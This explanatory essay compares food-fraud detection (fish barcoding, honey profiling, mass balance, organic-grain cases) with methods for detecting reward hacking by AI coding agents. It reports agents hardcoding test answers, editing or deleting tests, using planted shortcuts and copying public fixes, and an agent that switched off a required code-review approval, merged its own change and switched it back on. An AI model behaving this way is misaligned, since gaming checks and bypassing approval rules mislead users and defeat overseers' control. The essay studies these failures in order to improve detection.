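*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways of detecting reward hacking on the same work. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests and ten minutes for each. They held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and let the agents see and edit the rest.

The first detector flagged any program that passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. The second flagged changes to the test files. The third was an AI model that read the problem and the finished program, then judged whether the program was a legitimate attempt. Its instructions listed common cheats but also covered any other signs of reward hacking, so it was only partly a targeted test. People reviewed the flagged cases.

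| Detector | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 4 of 14 flagged programs were honest attempts that were too slow or overlooked a special case | 3 programs passed every test without solving the problem in general |
| Changes to test files | Google's agent deleted a test file several times after its correct program had passed | Any cheating inside the program itself |
| GPT-5 as judge | 1 on clear problems, 2 on ambiguous ones | None known on clear problems, 2 on ambiguous ones |

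The three cases that the held-out tests missed came from Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4. Its programs relied on shortcuts that happened to work for every test case but would fail on other inputs. The held-out tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps. SpecBench's held-out tests, which combined features, were probably harder to pass by luck.

Held-out tests also missed some cheats because the cheating failed. Claude Code wrote answers to particular tests into its code on three of the clear problems, and in two of those cases the program still failed the visible tests. A user who wants working software can ignore those two cases, since the program doesn't work anyway, but a researcher counting how often agents cheat has to include them.

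Overall, the judge was the best detector, and Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added little to it. This result is encouraging but rests on only 12 confirmed cases. The researchers only spot-checked the work that no detector had flagged, so they may have missed some cheating. The judge also read only the finished program, so unlike the second detector, it could not have detected that an agent had altered the test files.

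Some results depended on what the researchers counted as cheating. On 20.7% of the clear problems, Claude Code submitted what they call a heuristic solution, such as a program that solves small cases properly and returns a fixed answer for large ones. They class this as undesirable but not as reward hacking. Such a program would be useful to the user if the agent openly described it as a partial solution, but misleading if the agent presented it as finished.

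Bad tests seemed to encourage cheating. In nine of the problems, the tests rejected some correct answers or contained an error. The agents wrote answers to particular tests into their code on 22% to 44% of these nine problems, compared with 0% to 2.1% of the clear problems. The sample is too small for precise rates, but the difference is large.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

A laboratory can check a targeted test by adding a known amount of the substitute to a genuine food. If the test does not flag this spiked sample, the test is at fault, because the laboratory knows the sample contains the substitute. Most AI work lacks this certainty, because someone has to judge whether each suspicious program cheats.

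*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering a test in each programming task so that it contradicts the written description. In one task, the program has to count the numbers between 10 and 20 that meet certain conditions. The correct answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3, so any program that passes has violated the description.

The researchers made two impossible versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from programming contests. They changed a single expected answer in one version and added a test that contradicted an existing one in the other. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that the code failed the altered tests both with the original programmer's repair and with no change. They told the agents not to edit the tests, and to stop and report any that were flawed.

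GPT-5 passed, and therefore cheated, on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It did so on only 2.9% of the contest problems with one changed answer. Some agents edited the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote programs that recognised a particular test or gave different answers to the same question on different occasions.

Gabor and colleagues object that correcting a faulty test is arguably what a user would want, even if it breaks an instruction. That is a reasonable defence of an agent that repairs the test and says so, but it doesn't excuse a program that recognises the faulty test and returns the wrong answer needed to pass it.

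Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce cheating:

- **Stricter instructions.** On contest problems with contradictory tests, the wording of the instructions could reduce GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest wording. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only reduced GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.
- **A way out.** When agents could stop and ask for a person's help, GPT-5's rate on those larger tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
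- **Hidden tests.** Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

Thaman found more cheating on harder tasks, but in ImpossibleBench agents cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. The two results may be compatible. Thaman made the honest work harder without changing the shortcuts. In ImpossibleBench, honest work can never pass, so tasks differ mainly in how hard it is to cheat, and cheating in a large, complicated program also takes effort.

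Like spiked samples, the impossible tasks can test a detector. Zhong and colleagues gave two Claude models transcripts of successful cheats, mixed with transcripts of agents that had passed the original tasks. The models caught 86–89% of the cheats on contest problems. On SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. In one missed case, an agent claimed that its change kept the program compatible with older versions, and the judge accepted the claim even though the change contradicted the task.

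These judges are old, so newer ones may catch more. Still, the results suggest that the judge did well in EvilGenie partly because the problems were short and self-contained, as Gabor and colleagues acknowledge. The models devised the cheats in ImpossibleBench themselves, so those cheats test a detector more realistically than faults invented by researchers.

Tests with impossible tasks can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat when honest work can succeed, just as a food laboratory can't use its spiked samples to estimate how much of the honey in shops contains syrup.

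### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also put a shortcut into a solvable task and see whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this with 21 text-based games. In some, a hidden file contained the solution, or the game's code had a fault the agent could exploit. In others, the agent could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. Software recorded any use of these shortcuts, so nobody had to interpret the agent's behaviour.

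The table gives the share of three-game runs in which five of the twelve models used each shortcut.

| Model | Hidden solution | Faulty game code | Reading opponent's instructions | Altering opponent's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
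| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |

A tester who planted only the hidden solution would have concluded that GPT-5.4 doesn't cheat, and one who planted only the faulty code would have thought Gemini 3.1 Pro the most honest of the five models. Each figure for faulty code comes from about 25 runs, so small differences mean little, but many of the differences are large. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's behaviour with one kind of shortcut does not predict its behaviour with another.

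Some of the shortcuts are also debatable evidence of cheating. The researchers flag an agent as soon as it reads the hidden solution, even if it doesn't use it. An agent exploring its files might open one without knowing what it contained, much as a factory can accidentally get traces of horse into beef. Repeated use is stronger evidence. In a separate experiment with ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, agents that had used the hidden solution once almost always used it again.

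The software detects only the shortcuts that the researchers planted. If an agent won by exploiting some other fault in the game, the software would count the win as legitimate.

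## Comparing a sample with genuine examples

A laboratory can't run a targeted test for a substitute that nobody has thought of, but it can check whether a food differs from samples known to be genuine. This untargeted test needs a reference library of measurements from genuine samples, and mistakes or gaps in the library lead to wrong verdicts. Comparison works well for fish, because the label names a species and most species have recognisable DNA. Honey is harder because two genuine jars can differ greatly.

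### Identifying fish by their DNA

Unlike the Irish tests for horsemeat, DNA barcoding can identify a species that nobody suspected, which helps in the fish trade, where sellers deal in more than 12,000 species. It uses a gene called COI, which all animals have but which differs slightly between species. In 2003 the biologist Paul Hebert and colleagues proposed a stretch of about 650 DNA letters from this gene as a barcode. FAO's *Food fraud in the fisheries and aquaculture sector* (2026) describes the method:

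1. A technician extracts DNA from a small piece of fish.
2. The technician copies the barcode many times by PCR, using "universal" primers. These are short pieces of DNA that attach on either side of the barcode in a wide range of species.
3. A sequencing machine reads the order of the letters.
4. Software searches a reference library for the closest match.

Suppose a restaurant sells a fish as red snapper. If its barcode matches tilapia at 648 of 650 positions and red snapper at only 540, the fish is tilapia. The answer is less clear when the two species are closely related, because their barcodes may be almost identical.

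Processing can also make species harder to identify. Canning breaks DNA into fragments that are often too short to contain the full barcode, so laboratories read a shorter stretch, a "mini-barcode", which has fewer letters that can differ between species. A fish burger may contain several species, so laboratories use metabarcoding, which reads many barcodes from one sample at once. This can show which species are present but is poor at showing how much of each there is, because the primers copy some species' DNA more readily than others' and the number of copies of COI varies between tissues.

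The library can also be wrong. Most studies of seafood have relied on GenBank, a free public collection of DNA sequences, and many use BOLD, a library built for barcoding. Critics have found misidentified species, missing information and inconsistent names in these collections. If a researcher once filed a cod's barcode under "haddock", a laboratory that matches its sample to that entry will repeat the mistake, however carefully it read the DNA. FAO recommends that laboratories check the relevant entries first or build their own library.

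Even a perfect barcode match establishes only the species. Farmed and wild Atlantic salmon have the same barcode, so laboratories tell them apart by their fats, which differ with diet. Laboratories can also measure forms of carbon and nitrogen to find out where a fish came from. Barcoding doesn't show whether a fish has been frozen, and there is no standard method for finding out. It also doesn't show whether the catch was legal. FAO describes crews that exceed their quota of Atlantic bluefin tuna and sell the extra fish as yellowfin, a cheaper species. Barcoding would reveal the false name, but it would not reveal the illegal catch if the crews sold the same fish as bluefin.

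A wrong species name can be a mistake rather than fraud. Young yellowfin and bigeye tuna look very similar, and crews sort their catch more by size than by species. At a processing plant in Cabo Verde that mainly supplies the European Union, researchers used DNA barcoding and found that 33% of the tuna they tested had the wrong species name. The errors began when the boats landed their catch.

### How much fish is mislabelled

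FAO estimates that up to 20% of fish and other aquatic products are mislabelled. The estimate is based partly on a 2016 review by Oceana, a conservation group, which found that one in five of more than 25,000 samples was a different species from the one on the label. But FAO also says no solid baseline studies exist.

Rates of fish mislabelling vary widely between studies, partly because researchers often choose fish they already suspect. Researchers in Paris found that 3% of 100 samples were mislabelled, while researchers in Brussels found that 31% of 280 restaurant dishes were.

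Luque and Donlan (2019), in *The characterization of seafood mislabeling*, tried to allow for this. They combined 141 studies published up to 2017, with about 27,000 samples, and counted only cases where one product had physically replaced another. The studies' simple average mislabeling rate was 30%. A statistical model that gave less weight to small studies reduced this to 24%. When they estimated a separate rate for each of the 28 products with enough data, the typical rate was 8%, with a 95% interval from 4% to about 15%.

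The drop occurs because a few products have very high rates and most do not. Red snapper had an estimated rate of 74%, European hake 40% and fish sold as grouper 30%, but fish sold simply as salmon had a rate of about 1%. A study that tests a lot of red snapper will produce a high average that is a poor guide to the rate for salmon.

These product rates are uncertain. Half the time, a study tested three or fewer samples of a product, and 73% of the rates that individual studies found for individual products were either 0% or 100%. The interval for red snapper's rate runs from 22% to 92%.

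American data show a similar pattern. *A meta-analysis of seafood species mislabeling in the United States*, by Ahles, Mireles DeWitt and Hellberg, combined 35 studies of samples collected between 2010 and 2023. The ten seafoods that Americans eat most make up 76% of consumption but made up only 43% of the samples.

| Source | What the figure covers | Wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| FAO | Studies worldwide | Up to 20% |
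| Luque and Donlan | Typical study, worldwide | 24% |
| Luque and Donlan | Typical product, worldwide | 8% |
| Ahles and colleagues | All US samples | 26.2% |
| Ahles and colleagues | Most often investigated species outside the top ten | 42.5% |
| Ahles and colleagues | Ten most eaten seafoods | 13.9% |

None of these figures is the share of all fish sold under the wrong name. Luque and Donlan's 8%, for example, gives red snapper and salmon equal weight, although people eat far more salmon. A shopper would learn more from the rate for the fish she is buying. Ahles and colleagues found no substitution among 50 samples of tilapia, which is cheap, so sellers gain little by passing off other fish as tilapia.

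### Ten years of testing in Los Angeles

Between 2012 and 2015, students ordered nine popular kinds of fish at 26 sushi restaurants in Los Angeles and took samples for DNA barcoding. Willette explains in *Using DNA barcoding to track seafood mislabeling in Los Angeles restaurants* that most earlier studies had covered only one year, so they could not show whether stricter labelling rules made a difference. Across the restaurant samples and others from a few grocery stores, 47% were mislabelled. In the sushi restaurants, all the fish sold as red snapper or halibut were mislabelled, compared with fewer than 10% of those sold as tuna or salmon.

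Researchers, restaurants and government agencies set up the Los Angeles Seafood Monitoring Project in 2018. The project explains the naming rules to restaurants, advises them on labelling and regularly tests their fish without warning them which samples it will take. Willette, Andrade and colleagues found that mislabelling was a third as common at partner restaurants as at others (*Outreach & DNA-based monitoring facilitate 3-fold reduction in seafood mislabeling*, 2025).

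According to FAO, the average rate in Los Angeles fell from 47% to 16% over ten years, a drop of about two-thirds. *Turning the Tide*, an announcement from the researchers' own university, Loyola Marymount, reports a drop of 65% at participating restaurants but only 19% overall. FAO's figures therefore seem to describe only the participating restaurants.

The project probably helped, but the comparison with other restaurants doesn't show by how much. Restaurants that agreed to regular testing may already have been more careful than the rest. US regulators have also recently accepted the Japanese names "kanpachi" for amberjack and "madai" for sea bream, so a label that used to be wrong can now be right for the same fish.

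In *The last mile challenge*, Willette, Esteves and colleagues (2021) DNA-barcoded fish sold in Los Angeles with a sustainable-fishing certificate. Most of the mislabelling they found involved either a close relative of the named species or a name that US rules don't allow. A DNA match identifies the fish, but someone still has to decide whether the label was an acceptable description of it.

### Profiling honey

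The composition of genuine honey varies with the flowers, the region, the species of bee, the year and the point in the season. A laboratory can therefore only check whether a sample's composition falls within the range found in genuine honeys.

The best-known way to do this is nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy. A technician dissolves some honey, puts it in a strong magnetic field and sends pulses of radio waves through it. The nuclei of hydrogen atoms respond at slightly different frequencies, depending on which other atoms surround them. The instrument plots the response as a graph with many peaks. A peak's position depends on the substance that caused it, and its size depends on how much of that substance is present, so one measurement can record sugars, acids and many minor compounds, including some that nobody has identified. Software then compares this profile with those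 of the honeys in a library.

The software has to consider the measurements together. Suppose that two substances tend to rise and fall together in genuine honey, with a correlation r of 0.8. One simple way to measure how unusual a sample is, called the Mahalanobis distance, is:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Here a and b are the amounts of the two substances, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. If both are two standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1. If one is two above and the other is two below, D is about 6.3. Each amount is equally unusual by itself, but the second combination hardly ever occurs in genuine honey. A cheat can therefore keep every substance within its normal range and still fail the test.

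The comparison has this power only if the library shows how all the substances vary together, which for fifty measurements means 1,225 pairs. A library with too few honeys, or too few kinds of honey, will misrepresent what is normal.

Such a comparison usually classifies the sample as "typical" or "atypical". Unlike a marker for rice syrup, it doesn't identify a substitute. An atypical honey might contain syrup, or it might be a genuine honey of a kind missing from the library.

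### Twenty-four of 25 supermarket jars

A British test in 2024 shows how much this distinction matters. The Honey Authenticity Network UK sent 30 honeys to Celvia, an Estonian research institute that compares the mixture of DNA in a honey with that in more than 500 genuine honeys. Asian Trader's *British beekeepers urge retailers to stock local honey* reports that 24 of the 25 supermarket jars were atypical, while all five samples from British beekeepers were typical. The same test had flagged 80% of samples from Germany, 62% from Finland and all of those from Austria.

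The one supermarket jar that passed was also British, so the test may have separated British honey from the rest rather than genuine honey from adulterated honey. The results fit both explanations equally well, so they don't establish that nearly all supermarket honey is fake. About 95% of the honey sold in British shops is blended, often from several countries, and packers usually filter and warm it. If the library contained few such blends, a genuine one could look atypical.

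Five samples from beekeepers are also too few to show that the test rarely flags genuine honey. Even if the test wrongly flagged 45% of genuine British honeys, all five samples would still pass about one time in 20. A stronger trial would include imported blends known to be genuine, and the same blends with syrup added. Some of the 24 jars may well have contained syrup, but this test can't show how many.

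British regulators don't treat such a verdict as proof. The Food Standards Agency's *Exploring new methods to protect honey authenticity in the UK* (2025) says that no single test can confirm that honey is authentic. It describes untargeted methods as a quick way to screen for honeys that need more investigation, and advises combining them with other evidence, such as checks on where a honey came from. The agency has an interest in making this argument, since campaigners accuse the government of doing too little testing, but the advice follows from how the tests work.

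### Examining the library

Someone accused of selling fake honey may reasonably ask which genuine honeys the laboratory compared it with, but the laboratory often won't say. Companies have spent years building NMR libraries, some with tens of thousands of entries, and they keep them private. Michael Walker, a food scientist quoted in Food Manufacture's *Honey authenticity*, says that published collections often contain few samples and cover only a narrow part of honey's natural variation.

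At a seminar in 2019, two owners of private libraries offered to open them to regulators, but only in disputes over formal enforcement. A group of experts chaired by Walker then worked out what an examiner should ask. Its *Framework for interrogation of honey authenticity databases* (2025) lists 150 questions on topics such as what the library is for, how the owner chose the samples and which ones they left out. One owner went through the questions with the group and could answer most of them fairly easily.

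The result can depend on whether the laboratory compared the sample with the whole library or only part of it. A mānuka honey may look unusual among all the world's honeys but normal among other mānuka honeys. The group therefore says that anyone who calls a sample "untypical" must specify what it is untypical of. It also recommends stating how strongly a result favours one explanation over another.

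The examiner also needs to know why the owner believes that the reference honeys are genuine. Where Elflein and Raezke relied partly on older tests, the *Protocol for the Collection of Honey Reference Samples* (2023), also from a British expert group, relies mainly on the history of each sample. It grades that history with a letter and a number:

- **Who took the sample.** An independent organisation earns an A, and the laboratory that owns the library a B. Producers earn a C if someone from either of these watches them and a D if nobody does. An E means that nobody knows how the sampling happened, or that untrained people did it.
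- **How they recorded it.** A 1 requires photographs or video with the time and location, stored so that nobody can alter them. Ordinary paper or electronic records earn a 4, and a sample with no records gets a 6.

A laboratory could then report that a honey was inconsistent with the A1 samples in its library, which is much more informative to a court than "atypical". The protocol warns that a library of only British honey can't be used to judge honey from elsewhere. Honey from the same place can also vary considerably from year to year, so a sample is best compared with honey from the same year.

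To include a supermarket blend, the owner should be able to trace each honey in it back to the beekeeper. But according to the protocol, full traceability at every stage of the supply chain would probably cost too much. Libraries will therefore keep mixing good samples with doubtful ones, though the grades at least show the reader which are which.

### Comparing an AI's result with a known end state

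Some tasks for AI agents are like identifying a fish, because there is one right result and the checker knows it in advance. If a customer asks to move a booking to Tuesday, the airline's database should then show the booking on Tuesday and no other changes.

For the benchmark τ-bench, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), most of them from the customer service company Sierra, built simulated databases for a shop and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent under test has tools for looking up and changing records and a document of company rules, such as which tickets the airline will refund. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's replies for facts that the customer needed.

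The agent can't pass this check by being polite or persuasive, because the database will show the booking on Tuesday only if the agent has moved it there. The agent is free to reach that result in its own way.

But the comparison fails when the right result is no change. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. In many of these tasks, the customer asks for something that the rules forbid, so the agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes even though the customer gets no answer.

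In terms of the three questions from the first section, success on these tasks leaves no sign that failure doesn't also leave. Food laboratories guard against a similar error by running a blank, a sample with no DNA, to check that the test doesn't report a match. The equivalent here is an agent that does nothing, which takes almost no effort to run. Every benchmark that compares end states should report that agent's score.

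Searching replies for the right fact can also fail, because an agent could pass by listing every possible refund if the software looks only for the correct one. Matching can also accept a wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues describe a case from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, in which the checker accepted "45 + 8 minutes" as the length of a journey that takes 63 minutes.

Sierra released a successor, τ²-bench, in 2025, with corrections to the code and a new set of telephone support tasks. In these tasks, something is typically broken at the start, such as the mobile data on the customer's phone, and the software checks whether it works at the end, so an agent that does nothing will generally fail. This is better than adding a special rule against doing nothing, because success now requires a visible change. It doesn't suit every task, though, because sometimes the agent should refuse.

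End-state comparison also depends on the answer key, as barcoding depends on the names in GenBank. In one τ²-bench task, a customer wants to change a flight on a basic economy ticket, which the airline's rules don't allow. Anthropic reported in its 2025 announcement of Claude Opus 4.5 that the model proposed upgrading the cabin first and then changing the flight, since the rules allow upgrades and allow changes to tickets in the higher cabin. The benchmark counted this as a failure because its writers had not anticipated this solution.

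The customer would have been delighted, but the airline might have seen an exploit. Anthropic acknowledged that a similar way around a rule could count as reward hacking in another setting. The mismatch correctly showed that the model had done something unexpected. Judging whether it had done good work required knowing what the airline wanted its rules to achieve, and the database didn't record that.

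### When good work takes many forms

Most work that people give to AI agents can be done well in more than one way. Ten competent programmers would write ten different programs for the same job, and ten good reports on a company might share few sentences. A library of good examples can show what is common, but an unusual program may be wrong, dishonest or better than all the examples.

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators at first took for a mistake. DeepMind put the chance that a human expert would choose it at about one in 10,000. An untargeted test based on human games would have flagged the move as highly atypical, even though it turned out to be one of the best of the match. Go has a winner, so everyone could soon see that the move was good, but a strange argument in a research report may have no clear outcome to judge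 it by.

The opposite error, accepting bad work because it looks typical, is at least as serious. Bad work can look typical especially when a model has learned the style of good work from its training examples. For example, a report with an invented figure in a familiar sentence still looks typical.

Anomaly detection therefore seems more promising for checking an AI's behaviour than the quality of its work. The checker could record the AI's actions or activations on tasks where people trust it, then flag departures from the normal pattern.

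Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, tested the second approach. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question, and to answer correctly otherwise. To flag the false answers, a detector compared the models' activations with those from trusted questions. Given one false answer and one normal one, it rated the false one as more anomalous about 95% of the time.

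That result is encouraging but comes from an artificial setting. The researchers planted the errors and always paired them with one name, so the detector may have responded partly to the name. The models are also very old now. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that determined attackers could often get harmful answers from a model while keeping its activations within the normal range, so normal activations don't prove good behaviour.

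Reference examples are also hard to choose. In a library built from the benchmark attempts in which METR usually caught Claude Opus 4.6 trying to reward hack, cheating would be typical and the honest attempts would stand out. The developers of such a detector need verified examples and a record of who verified them and how. The grades in the honey protocol could easily be adapted for this. An A might mean that an independent reviewer had read the full transcript (the step-by-step record of what the agent wrote and did), and an E might mean that nobody knew whether anyone had read it.

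Anomaly detection is probably best suited to repetitive work. Suppose a company's agent handles thousands of refunds a week, and staff have checked a large sample. Normal refunds involve the same few records and tools, so an agent that opened the payroll files would be easy to spot. The company wouldn't have to predict which files a misbehaving agent might open. An agent that does a different research project every day has no such routine, so almost everything it does might look new.

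Even a good library of behaviour goes out of date. When the company replaces its model with a newer one, the new agent may do the job well while taking fewer steps or using the tools in a different order. The old library would then flag legitimate work, much as a library built from one year's honeys can flag genuine honey from the next. The company would have to check a fresh sample of refunds before trusting the alarms again.

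## Checking records and quantities

Laboratory tests can rarely show whether a crop is organic or whether a fish was legally caught. They might detect weedkiller on a crop sold as organic, but only if somebody took the sample before the residue washed away. Inspectors therefore mostly check such claims through records. They trace the product back through the businesses that handled it and work out whether each business could have had as much as it sold.

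### One step back, one step forward

EU law requires a food business to know who supplied each product and which businesses it sold the product to, a rule known as "one step back, one step forward". A company that bottles olive oil must know which wholesaler supplied the oil. To trace a bottle back to an olive grove, an inspector may have to examine the records of the bottler, the wholesaler, the mill and the farmer in turn. The inspector can trace the oil only as far as the first business with missing or unreliable records.

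A food's supply chain can be long. The US agriculture department's 2023 rules, *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement*, describe a typical route by which organic maize becomes organic eggs. The route runs from the maize farm through a grain elevator, a trader, a storage site, a grain supplier, a feed processor, an egg producer and a distributor to the shop. The trader, the storage site and the distributor on this route have no organic certification, so no organic inspector visits them. Maize is only one of several ingredients in the hens' feed.

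The European Court of Auditors asked the authorities in Belgium, Greece, Italy and Spain to trace the 24 virgin and extra virgin oils in its shop sample, which had to be labelled with their origin. Records for oil from the EU should lead to the area where the olives grew and the mill that pressed them, while records for other oil need only lead to the country of origin.

| Origin on the label | Oils | Origin confirmed |
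|---|---|---|
| One EU country | 16 | 16 |
| Several EU countries | 4 | 2 |
| EU and non-EU countries | 4 | 2 |

All four failures were among the eight oils from more than one country. If borders made no difference, that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The authorities traced 12 oils to the farmers, but could not fully trace any oil to a farm outside their own country.

One reason is that each country keeps its own records. Spain and Italy have electronic registers of every movement of olive oil. Spanish businesses have to record a delivery before the oil leaves, while Italian businesses can record it up to six days afterwards. Greece had no such register at the time of the audit, and its inspectors usually check only the immediate supplier. Belgian authorities don't check whether the stated origin is accurate. The auditors found that authorities in different countries did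 not always cooperate effectively, and the one-step rule does not apply outside the EU.

A label may be true even if an inspector can't confirm the oil's origin. Nor does a complete paper trail prove the label true, because the documents describe the oil delivered to the bottler, which may not be all that is in the bottle. A bottler could buy 100 tonnes of well-documented Greek oil, mix in 30 tonnes of something cheaper and sell all 130 tonnes under the same paperwork, with every bottle still traceable to a real Greek farm.

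### Adding up the quantities

Mass balance can expose this bottler. It means checking that the quantity sold could have come from the quantity produced or bought:

most that could have been sold = opening stock + purchases + production − losses − closing stock

Suppose that the bottler's records for the year show these amounts of Greek extra virgin oil:

| Item | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 20 |
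| Purchases | + 100 |
| Spills, filtering and other normal losses | − 2 |
| Stock on 31 December | − 18 |
| **Most that could have been sold** | **100** |
| Sales according to invoices | 130 |
| **Unexplained** | **30** |

The inspector now knows that something is wrong without testing any oil. The calculation doesn't identify the extra 30 tonnes or the bottles they went into. The explanation could also be innocent, such as a delivery a clerk forgot to enter. Small frauds are harder to find, because stock measurements and loss estimates are never exact. If the inspector can estimate the stock only to within three tonnes, a bottler who adds two tonnes of cheaper oil will probably not be caught.

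CCOF's *Farm Inspection Prep Checklist* (2025), from an American organic certifier, tells farmers to have their records of sales, purchases, production, losses and stock ready. The inspector picks at least one organic product and a period to audit, so the farmer can't choose which figures to show. On farms, inspectors also compare sales with what the land could yield. USDA recommends this yield check in addition to mass balance, since a farmer could buy ordinary grain and record it as part of his own organic harvest. His books would balance, but the recorded harvest would be larger than his fields could produce.

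Since March 2024, US organic certifiers have had to include mass balance checks in their annual inspections. The European auditors found that only Spain and Italy did these checks systematically for olive oil.

### Two farmers who sold too much

Bernard Saul grew alfalfa seed in Bliss, Idaho. According to *Owners of Saul Farms Plead Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Idaho, he told his certifiers that he produced 35,000 to 50,000 pounds of organic seed a year. From 2010 to September 2015 he bought about 2.1 million pounds of ordinary seed, which he sold as organic for over a dollar more per pound. In 2013 he bought 545,182 pounds, more than ten times the largest harvest he had declared.

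An inspection limited to Saul's declared figures would have found nothing wrong, because he had disclosed neither the purchases nor the sales. The discrepancy came to light in March 2015, when an inspector named Jason Laney visited another company's seed-coating plant and the manager mentioned that Saul had delivered around 300,000 pounds in eight months. Laney had inspected Saul's farm the year before and knew that it should produce only about 15% of that, Atlas Obscura reports. The state agriculture department referred the case to federal investigators, and Saul received a three-year prison sentence, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Developments Bulletin* (2016).

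Randy Constant's fraud was much larger. He farmed in Missouri and sold grain through a brokerage in Iowa. *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Iowa, reports that he sold more than 11.5 million bushels of grain between 2010 and 2017 and falsely marketed over 90% of it as organic. He told customers the grain came from his own certified fields, but he had bought it from other growers, sprayed his fields with unauthorised chemicals or mixed organic grain with ordinary grain. In 2016 his sales equalled about 7% of the comparable organic maize grown in the United States and 8% of the organic soybeans.

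A rough yield check makes this implausible. Even at 150 bushels an acre, a good yield for organic maize and far more than soybeans produce, Constant would have needed around 10,000 acres of organic land every year. Investigators concluded he did not have access to enough.

Yet years of inspections missed the fraud. Federal prosecutor Anthony Morfitt, quoted in the Associated Press' *Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (2020), said the case began when a competitor noticed that Constant was selling too much grain at too low a price. In a St. Louis Public Radio report, Mark Kastel, co-founder of an organic industry watchdog, said instead that the fraud ended only when buyers found genetically modified material in the grain. Buyers found such material in a shipment of Constant's soybeans in 2007, but he kept selling for another ten years. Morfitt's account of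 how the criminal case started is probably more reliable, since he prosecuted it.

Constant also seems to have split his sales between companies. His former business partner, Glen Borgerding, came to suspect that their joint company had handled only about a third of the grain Constant sold as organic in 2006. If so, an inspector could have checked that company's books and found that they balanced. USDA argues that its new rules would have helped stop the fraud earlier. The department is defending its own rules, but the argument is plausible if inspectors compare records from more than one business.

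### What a blockchain can and can't fix

Companies sometimes propose using blockchains to fix unreliable food records. A blockchain is a database that several parties hold copies of. Each new block of entries includes a short code, called a hash, that a computer calculates from the previous block. Changing even one character of a block changes its hash, so someone who altered an old entry would have to recalculate every later block and persuade the other parties to accept the new version.

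This protects an entry from later changes, but it protects a false entry equally well. If Saul had entered 300,000 pounds of ordinary seed as his own organic harvest, the blockchain would have preserved that entry exactly, and his customers would have received the seed with a complete and unaltered but false history. Nothing in the database connects the word "organic" to the seed in the sack, so somebody still has to visit the farm.

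A shared record can make mass balance easier. If Saul and the coating plant had both entered their quantities in one system, software could have compared the deliveries with his declared harvest. A register run by a regulator would be enough, without a blockchain. US import rules similarly let a certifier issue an import certificate only for an amount of product that it has verified as organic, so an exporter can't use one certificate for unlimited grain.

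### Records of an agent's work

For an AI agent, the main records are the transcript, the logs of the computers it used and its final report. The transcript mixes statements by the agent with text produced by other software, though people often treat it as a single piece of evidence.

| Record | Who or what produces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | The agent | Can contain false claims |
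| Written reasoning | The agent | Can leave things out, especially if developers penalise what appears there |
| Commands | The agent chooses them and software records them | Show what the agent tried, not whether it worked |
| Output of commands | The program that ran | The agent may have written or altered that program |
| Logs on a separate system | Software that the agent can't reach | Cover only what passes through that system |

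The line "256 tests passed" is fairly good evidence if a standard testing program that the agent has not altered printed it, but no better than the agent's own report if it came from a script the agent wrote to print those words. Storing the transcript so that nobody can change it would stop an agent from deleting a failed test, but it would also preserve any false statements.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes an agent working on a project whose settings required another person to approve any change to the main code. The agent told the user "Both CI runs green. Merging now", meaning the automatic checks had passed. It then switched off the approval requirement, merged its own change and switched the requirement back on. Anyone who checked the settings afterwards would have seen the requirement switched on, but the transcript contained the commands the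 agent had used.

### Finding copied answers in transcripts

Cursor's AI auditor, mentioned in the first section, judged that a Claude model had copied 63% of its successful repairs on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark. Jain explains in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the benchmark's official repairs are already public, so an agent with internet access can sometimes find one.

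The auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. For each one, the auditor saw the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the repair had passed. In 57% of the transcripts, the agent found the repair on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's stored history, which still contained the later repair.

Jain reports no human check of the auditor's verdicts, but Cursor ran an experiment that supports the general finding. It removed the stored history and blocked internet access except to a list of sites for downloading standard software. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

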